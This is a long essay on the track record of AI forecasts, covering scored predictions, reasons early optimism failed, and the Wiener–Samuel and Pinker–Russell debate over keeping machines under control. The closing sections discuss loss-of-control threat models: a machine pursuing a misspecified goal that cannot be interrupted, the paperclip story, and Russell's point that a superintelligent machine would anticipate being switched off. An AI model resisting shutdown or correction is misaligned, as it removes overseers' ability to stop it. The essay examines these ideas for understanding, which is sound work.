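An official proctor gave the start-up Axiom the problems for each half of the December 2025 Putnam exam as that half began. Its program AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 by the end of the exam and the other 4 over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the company has published them. The best human score was 110 out of 120, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* by the Mathematical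 Association of America, which runs the competition.

At 10 points per problem, the eight solutions would have earned about 80 points within the time limit, so the program did not yet match the best student under exam conditions. It solved the remaining problems within a few more days. The milestone sets no time limit for the exam and requires only that a well-funded laboratory could do this within a year. The forecast was therefore about 25 years too late on a generous reading, and only slightly less on a strict one. A forecast of 5% for something that happened scores 0.90.

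Folding laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than expected. The median researcher expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as an ordinary clothing-shop employee within five and a half years, by the end of 2021. Levermore judged the milestone unmet more than a year after that date. Robots have folded clothes in company demonstrations since then, including one by the start-up Physical Intelligence in 2024, but folding clothes in a demonstration doesn't prove that a robot is as fast as a shop employee. The researchers expected this milestone about three decades before the Putnam milestone, and they may have had the order backwards.

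### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies prediction, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field. Others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The institute encouraged them to argue with each other and try to change one another's minds. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

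One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In July 2025 AI systems performed at the gold-medal level. The other three outcomes in the table are language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The percentages are the chances forecasters gave to the outcomes that occurred.

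| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each line is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. However, all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong, so the failures are not independent.

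The superforecasters did poorly on AI, but over all 38 questions they were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, neither the superforecasters nor the experts beat a simple rule that assumes no change, or one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was considerably better than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

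The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 600,000. The actual figure was 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were closer on AI, which progressed quickly, but further off on climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may come less from knowledge of AI than from a general confidence in the technology they work on.

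To learn whose views of the long-term future deserve the most trust, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the main risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test was weak because it had few questions, many of them unrelated to AI. The results don't show that the people most worried about AI are better or worse forecasters than others, and someone who underestimated the Olympiad result could still be right or wrong about loss of control.

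### Forecasts that ran early

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming new AI systems during 2027 and then improves so quickly that it becomes superintelligent. The scenario includes many dated figures. The group scored those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress that year ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take about a year and a half.

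The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. The group averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate the average. That choice is reasonable, but the forecasters calculated the figure themselves and had a good deal of room for judgement in doing so.

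Individual results varied around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had a leading company reaching that figure in June. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the starting point.

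Progress looked slowest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score rose to only 74.5%. Flawed tests may explain part of this shortfall. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up about one in six of the 500.

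If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, the leap to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end by mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its model puts the leap between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates extrapolate from 2025 alone, the least controversial part of the scenario. The training pauses of 2026 cannot explain why progress fell short of the scenario, because the grading covers only the period before they began.

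Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a bolder claim in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's own figures are the most favourable test of this. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share at more than 90% later that year. The first half of the claim therefore came true at Anthropic about a year late, and Amodei had not limited it to his own company.

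Missing a change of that size by a year is a much smaller error than Simon's chess forecast, which missed by thirty years. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the job it has taken over. In August 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code but completed only 26% of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

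Forecasters who publish yearly predictions differ in how strongly they tend to predict events too early. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Most predicted that something would happen within twelve months, so a miss probably means it had not happened by then. The forecasts did not include probabilities, so it is impossible to say whether a hit rate of 48% is good.

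### Where the errors now lie

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people. The same people answered every question, which makes it easier to compare fields. Most were recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

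| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
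| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(The starting figures for RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified include OpenAI's model o3, whose results came out around the time the survey opened.)

Forecasts are now most clearly too late in mathematics and cybersecurity. In mathematics, the error was largest for forecasts made in 2016 and 2022, and had almost disappeared by the end of 2024, when forecasters had seen the newest models. In cybersecurity, forecasts made only a year ahead were still 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny, but such caution did not keep the published scores down.

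Respondents made a similar error about biology and weapons. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high. It did, so their Brier score on that question was 0.49. Many had doubted that a model could give much practical help to people with only basic training. Revenue was also nearly twice what respondents forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a more recent one would have raised a typical high forecast only to about $19 billion.

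These underestimates are more informative than those of the 2022 tournament because general scepticism about AI can hardly explain them. This group expected faster progress than almost anyone, and its forecasts for hacking and revenue were still too low.

Forecasts tend to be too early when a machine has to handle objects, as with the laundry, and when they predict how people or organisations will respond. The public worried about technology much less than the 2025 forecasters expected. The speed-up in AI research was also slower than *AI 2027* predicted, although the speed-up depends on both how well machines do the work and how companies organise it.

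Forecasts about programming have erred in both directions. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to write simple, readable Python code by 2026, and Levermore judged that one could by early 2023. Forecasters in 2025 were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench, and Amodei was too optimistic about code in general. By then the task had changed from writing a sorting program to repairing real software, and the forecasters had changed from a broad sample of researchers to people who mostly expected rapid progress. Some of the apparent difference between fields therefore comes from who made the forecasts.

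The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that particular abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Someone who extends a smooth trend may therefore predict average performance about right but still not know when a particular skill will appear. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

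### What researchers expect now

AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey three times. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and separately every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of answers | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
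| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three rounds come from the survey papers, and those for the newest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task hardly moved, and the date for occupations moved later. The date for every task then came 12 or 13 years closer in the year that ChatGPT made language models widely known. The newest answer is 18 years ahead, within the 15-to-25-year range that contained over a third of the older forecasts.

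A later survey is not necessarily more reliable. Researchers may have learned from machines that did more than they expected, or they may have been influenced by the excitement of a boom, and their forecast dates would look the same either way. The sample also changed, from authors at two conferences in the first round to authors at six conferences and journals in the newest. Only 10% of the people invited to the newest round replied, and its designers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less there. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

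Survey respondents' combined forecast in 2016 was that AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in about 43 years, in 2059. By 2023 the forecast was 22 years, or 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The expected date had moved 14 years earlier in seven years, and respondents gave the 2023 forecast before the Olympiad and Putnam results.

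Forecasts vary as much with the respondents' backgrounds as with the passing of time. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Citation counts and years in the field made no clear difference. If experience does not bring the answers closer together, the average may reflect who replied as much as what researchers know.

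In a more recent but much smaller poll, from October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. Yet 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews's definition is much easier to meet than AI Impacts', so the two results conflict less sharply than they seem to.

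None of the scored forecasts is about human-level AI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Levermore warns that success in forecasting milestones a few years away may not carry over to events decades away.

One question from the 2022 tournament will give a partial answer in 2030. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both groups will score below 0.01 if he has not, but if he has, superforecasters will score 0.98 and domain experts 0.83.

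## The view that the machines were not able

Forecasters who gave probabilities have often misjudged how hard a task is for a machine. On one view, the same mistake explains nearly all the older failures too. The remaining work was much harder than it looked, so nobody had built the machines by the predicted dates, and there was nothing for safeguards to restrain.

Chess is the clearest example. Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would become champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", the only obstacle he allowed for. No ban was needed to keep the computer from winning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

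### Early success

The first programs made quick progress. Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played legal chess on a reduced board, and in 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work of logic. Herbert Gelernter's 1959 program proved school geometry theorems. A year later he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. By 1965 Dreyfus could count that prediction as a failure.

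The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained the mistake in a report on machine translation, which Dreyfus quotes. Researchers had easily solved many problems and felt that a working system was close, but these were the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Suppose a translation program has to overcome 100 difficulties and its designers deal with 90 of them in the first year. They seem to be nine-tenths finished, but if each of the last ten takes five years, they have done one year's work out of 51.

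### Tasks that come easily to people

The organisers of the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", made a less obvious mistake. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed the workshop in 1955 as a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves.

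Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. Its organisers had built computers or worked out the theory behind them, they split the problem into parts, and they knew that a machine could not try every possibility. Armstrong and colleagues infer that the organisers were confident because they had often reduced complicated problems to simple models, and the problems in the proposal looked similar. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do, so understanding an English sentence, which any small child can do, did not look harder.

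Reasoning takes a computer very little computation, while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. This reverses what people find hard, and researchers call it Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. People misjudge how hard these tasks are because they cannot observe most of what their own brains do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Seymour Papert (1968) pointed out that a person looking at a clear blue sky sees no trace of the separate points in the retina that produce the picture. He was arguing against a critic of AI, but his example also counts against the optimists, since it shows that a task can feel easy because the brain does the work unnoticed.

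The organisers did have one warning in how little memory computers had. The IBM 701, which Rochester designed, had 73,728 bits, enough for about three pages of text. Anyone who expected to build intelligence on such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues say that assumption was not obviously right or wrong in 1955.

They judge the proposal's predictions "very wrong", which seems harsh given the proposal's wording. It promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, and the Logic Theorist was arguably such an advance. The expectation that the other problems would be similarly difficult was wrong.

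The researchers surveyed in 2016 may have made much the same mistake when they expected laundry-folding robots long before a machine that could match the best Putnam students, although the paradox was well known by then. In the summer of 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no robot could repeatedly help an old person get in and out of bed, wash, or use the toilet. He also reported that no laboratory had shown a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home. Brooks grades his own predictions and has his own robot companies, so he is not a neutral judge, but he knows what goes wrong with robots in homes because a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in them.

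The paradox fits movement better than it fits perception. By early 2023, machines could transcribe speech and group pictures of unfamiliar objects, both of which people do without effort. A forecaster who relied on the paradox alone would have expected these achievements later than they came.

### Words that resist definition

Armstrong and colleagues draw another lesson from Dartmouth. The organisers understood ideas such as language and creativity informally, and could capture part of that understanding in a formal model. They took this as a sign that they could capture all of it.

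A person who reads "The waiter brought the soup and the bill, but it was cold" knows at once that the soup was cold. For a machine to work this out from written rules, a programmer has to add the fact that diners care about the temperature of the soup but not of the bill. This approach was difficult because other sentences need different facts, and a programmer cannot list them all in advance.

Familiar words in a program could hide its limits. SHRDLU, a program from about 1971, had words such as "red", "block" and "pick up" in its vocabulary and responded sensibly when asked to pick up a big red block, but it could not apply those ideas outside its own small world. An onlooker who saw the word "block" in the program could easily suppose that the program knew what a block was.

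Later programs avoided much of this difficulty. A neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, adjusts the strength of the connections as it is shown examples, so nobody has to define soup for it. Rule-writing was therefore a poor basis for the early forecasts, and its failure was weaker evidence about later programs than critics assumed.

### New ideas and missing feedback

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind, which needs only hard work and money, and insight, which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. People can forecast grind fairly well. For example, the number of components on a chip grew at a roughly steady pace for decades because thousands of engineers kept working on it. But nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, because that takes insight. Moravec and others who predicted when human-level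 AI would arrive by extending the growth of computing power were treating it as grind.

The history of neural networks looks more like insight. Brooks's August 2026 post *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* traces them from a first model of the neuron in 1943 to a standard version in 1960, success at labelling images in 2012, and language models about a decade later. People declared the approach dead many times along the way. Even a forecaster in 1960 who knew exactly how fast computers would improve would not have known which of the many research programmes would succeed, or when.

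Brooks's own record suggests that a feel for how often big ideas arrive does not help a forecaster say what the next one will do. At the start of 2018 he predicted that researchers would agree on the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and language models fitted that description in 2023. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that it would be language models, although the key paper had come out in June 2017.

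The distinction between grind and insight is not sharp, because some ideas are useless until computers are large enough to try them. In 1968 Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the machines of the day had failed.

Forecasters also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out whether they were right. Armstrong and colleagues summarise research showing that the quality of expert judgement depends more on the type of task than on the expert. Experts do better when they get quick feedback, can split the problem into parts, and are judging things rather than behaviour. The Dartmouth organisers had years of feedback about what computers could calculate, but none about how long it takes to build a machine that thinks. Armstrong and colleagues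 recommend splitting the forecast into parts, or asking experts to design a simple model and trusting it over their hunches.

These mechanisms can make forecasts too early or too late. Judging by a first success, or mistaking a partial definition for a complete one, makes a forecast too early. Missing feedback and unforeseen ideas can cause errors in either direction. Judging difficulty by human standards leads people to expect machines to do laundry sooner than they will, and mathematics later than they will. The founders of AI mostly made forecasts that were too early, which suggests that their main mistake was judging by their first successes.

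### Dreyfus and his critics

Dreyfus noticed the pattern of success and disappointment while it was happening. In his paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, he described work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in each. The worst case was translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years.

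Dreyfus argued that the difficulties all arose because people handle information in ways that the programs of the day did not. A chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board, while a program searches through moves by rules of thumb. People see what is essential in a problem, while a program uses trial and error. People also tolerate ambiguity, while a program has to list the possible meanings. Dreyfus thought computers could manage activities that do not need these abilities, but that the rest would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the brain.

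Armstrong and colleagues call much of Dreyfus's critique astoundingly prescient. He was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off. He was also right about the reasons, particularly ambiguity in language and the importance of context.

Researchers had several reasons to dismiss Dreyfus. He was a philosopher with no background in computing, he compared their field to alchemy, and he accused Simon of misleading the public. Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, complained in a long reply subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies* that Dreyfus got his facts wrong and relied on old papers. Dreyfus had meanwhile lost to a chess program.

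Papert also separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that computers have some limit in principle, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Papert's best argument was that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could succeed. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. Papert added that slow specialist work need not mean stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers who designed supersonic airliners worked on single problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone.

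Dreyfus's own paper contains evidence for Papert. Hao Wang's program proved all 52 theorems set for the Logic Theorist in under five minutes, without the human-style rules of thumb that Simon and his colleagues relied on. This shows that a machine can get the same result as people without working as they do.

However, Papert was too generous to his own side. In January 1968 he wrote that one could more easily accuse Simon of underestimating what AI had achieved and might achieve. Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer to become chess champion had passed two months earlier.

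Dreyfus was therefore right about the deadlines but wrong about the limits of digital computers. He suggested that those limits might be near, and that researchers could make no direct progress towards an intelligent machine with digital computers. By 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could point to digital computers that beat everyone at chess, translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Wollowski (2024) judged in a set of university course notes, *Alchemy and AI*, that neural networks outperformed people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. The notes do not give measurements. AI systems have since achieved gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which weakens the exception for problem solving.

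Neural networks support part of Dreyfus's case, since they succeed largely by learning patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. But they run on digital computers, which he thought unsuitable. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) allowed that someone could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, using parts sufficiently like a person's. He thought computers could not pick out what matters in a situation because they had no body. Physical work is where machines are weakest today, but lacking a body has limited their use of language far less than he expected.

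The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, wrote the preface to that book. In it he said that Dreyfus took slow progress as the sign of an impenetrable barrier, when it might be a normal part of overcoming great difficulties. Nobody could tell in 1972 which was true, because either would make progress slow. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the researchers of 1965 should at least have admitted that Dreyfus might be right. They add that believing every confident outsider would also have been a mistake, since most are wrong.

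### Brooks's seven errors

In an essay on predictions about AI and robots, Brooks (2017) lists seven errors. The table gives one of his examples of each.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Overestimating the short run and underestimating the long run | The US military nearly cancelled the satellite navigation system GPS several times, and farmers now use it to decide which seeds to plant where |
| Imagining magic | Isaac Newton, handed a phone, could not guess that it needs recharging |
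| Taking one performance for general competence | A program labels a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" but cannot say whether a person can eat a Frisbee |
| Reading too much into words such as "learn" | A program that "learns" a game cannot cope with a small change in its rules |
| Assuming exponential growth | The memory of a $400 iPod doubled yearly to 160 gigabytes in 2007, which would have meant 160,000 by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256 |
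| Changing one thing and leaving the rest of the world alone | In a film, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper |
| Expecting fast deployment | Some factories in 2017 still ran software from 1990 |

Only some of these errors support the view that the machines were not able. Mistaking performance for competence, reading too much into a word and assuming a trend will continue lead people to expect abilities too soon. The error about deployment concerns replacement, since a factory may keep its old equipment even when an able machine exists. Brooks aims the points about magic and films mainly at predictions of loss of control. He expects people to meet annoying machines long before dangerous ones, and to adjust as they do.

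Brooks's warning about magic also applies to sceptics, because someone who doesn't know a future machine's properties can't know its limits either. His argument is stronger when he asks for evidence about a particular machine, but such evidence goes out of date. For example, current language models that accept pictures can answer his questions about the Frisbee.

### Machines that are too dumb

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, because people trust them too much. On this view, machines that are not able still need safeguards. Someone who sees a program beat the best players at the board game Go assumes it must be clever in other ways. The same person may then trust a medical program with a disease it was never designed to recognise.

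Bundy's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the US government proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system had to act within seconds, so no person could check the alarm first. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. A rising moon and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, but people involved in the decision had prevented retaliation.

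Those people were a safeguard, and they restrained a machine that could not tell the moon from a missile. So the claim that safeguards had nothing to restrain is true only if it refers to machines able to overtake people. Less capable machines also needed restraint as soon as someone gave them authority over something dangerous.

Bundy's argument depends on machines being narrow. The chess computer Deep Blue could not drive a car, or even move its own pieces, and he expected the future to bring a "zoo" of such specialists. This was a fair description of machines in 2017, but a single language model can now translate, write software and answer exam questions in many subjects. His advice that machines should detect when a task is beyond them and warn their users still applies, because people are more likely to trust a broader machine with tasks it cannot do.

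### Where the explanation fits

Early predictions about translation and chess failed because the machines lacked the ability. Governments were paying for machine translation rather than restraining it, and they still did not get good translations.

The machines' lack of ability also explains most of the delay in household robots. Safety rules might keep a robot out of people's homes, but they would not stop a laboratory from showing that it works, and Brooks has seen no such demonstration. He also attributes the delay to a lack of research funding. In 2018 he expected governments to pay for basic research on helping the elderly, but they did not, so the robots may be missing partly because too few people tried to build them.

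The explanation does not fit cases in which a machine performed well and people kept the job anyway, as radiologists did. Its defenders can reply that the job must include some task the machine cannot do, and often that is true. But if their only evidence for such a task is that the job survived, the explanation cannot be refuted. To argue it fairly, they have to name the task beforehand and show that machines fail at it.

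Slow adoption of working machines explains some of these cases better, and Brooks himself describes it. Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though copies cost nothing to make, because businesses wait to see how others fare or do not want to change their habits. That estimate is based on a few examples, such as the operating system Linux, which began in 1991 and was adopted by Microsoft only in 2012.

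### Sceptics in 2026

The view still has defenders. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis argued in a 2015 review, which Bundy relied on, that many problems in common-sense reasoning remained intractable. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

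Some sceptical claims are now out of date. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page piece of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He took this as a sign that machines were far from surpassing people at writing AI systems. AI now writes most of the approved code at Anthropic. Someone could still deny that this is understanding, but the practical gap Brooks described has closed, at least for writing code. Most of the company's research and development still needs closer human supervision, so the wider gap remains.

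LeCun's claim is harder to test because it is about what one method will eventually be able to do. Neither a program's success at mathematics and code nor the method's failure so far to do everything people can shows whether it eventually will. Many researchers share his doubt. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, just over half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Dreyfus's error is a reason for caution, because he too saw real weaknesses in the methods of his day and mistook them for a limit on digital computers.

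Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If by then robots are folding laundry and dressing patients as deftly as people do, he will have been wrong about the kind of task where the sceptics' evidence is now strongest.

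## The view that engineers kept the machines under control

Machines have outdone people at some tasks for more than sixty years, and they have seldom done much harm that their makers could not stop. Some people credit the engineers, who designed the machines, tested them and corrected them when they went wrong. The argument goes back to a 1960 exchange in the journal *Science* between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example.

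### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common assumptions that a machine can produce only what people put into it and that people can therefore step in whenever they like. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener used games to explain how. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses those weights from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. The program considered only the factors its programmer had listed, but he could not foresee its tactics or the exact weights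 behind them.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they can build, but he worried about how long it would take them. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener also compared an operator who learns too late when to use the off switch to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

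The same problem could be much worse in war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Wiener concluded that people should be sure a machine's purpose is what they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it", before they start a machine they cannot interrupt.

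Wiener set no date for any of this. He would not say when a machine would play master chess, although friends who worked on the problem expected it in 10 to 25 years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is reasonable to say of the newspaper essay he drafted in 1949, which forecast mass unemployment and factories almost without employees. It is less fair to his 1960 paper, which warned that the danger would grow as machines became more capable.

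### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie," in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's, or lesser intentions derived from them by rules the programmer also wrote.

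Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel was talking about where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener about whether people can foresee the consequences of those aims in time to prevent them. Someone who writes down the rules of long division has, in Samuel's sense, put in the answer to every division sum, but still has to work out any particular one. Similarly, the bottle factory could ruin its owner by pursuing the aim it was given, without having a will of its own.

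Samuel's reply works better against another part of Wiener's paper, which compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. But a slave has wishes of his own from the start, and Samuel could fairly ask where a machine would get them.

He held this view for the rest of his career. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1964 he told Burck that machines might one day design more powerful machines, but only after people had learned enough to show them how. He reasoned that human control would therefore grow along with the machines. He allowed one exception, that a machine which imitated the brain's connections closely enough might act independently of people. He thought this about as likely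 as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

In 1981, 17 years after Wiener's death, Samuel reviewed one of Wiener's older, calmer papers. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see his fears turn out "largely unjustified". In the letter he sent with the review, Samuel (1981) admitted that it was hard to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so strongly. A leftover draft in the same file contains the blunter charge that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

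Samuel's evidence was how much good computers had done. He did not describe any occasion on which engineers had caught a machine going wrong. He also noted that automatic factories had been slow to arrive because even menial factory work requires vision, which machines lacked. Machines with such limited abilities were little test of whether people could control them.

### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known modern case in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, from which Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* is an extract. Engineers, he argues, develop AI as they develop any technology. They work step by step, design for several requirements at once, test before use and keep adjusting the result for safety. He borrows a remark from Stuart Russell, that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but simply about building bridges.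 (Russell himself is far more worried. Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, complains that people who would just switch a superintelligent machine off talk as if it were too stupid to think of that.)

Pinker mainly argues against a story in which someone tells an immensely capable machine to make paper clips and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips. He thinks the story is self-refuting because it requires people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that is clever enough to rearrange matter but unable to understand what the request meant.

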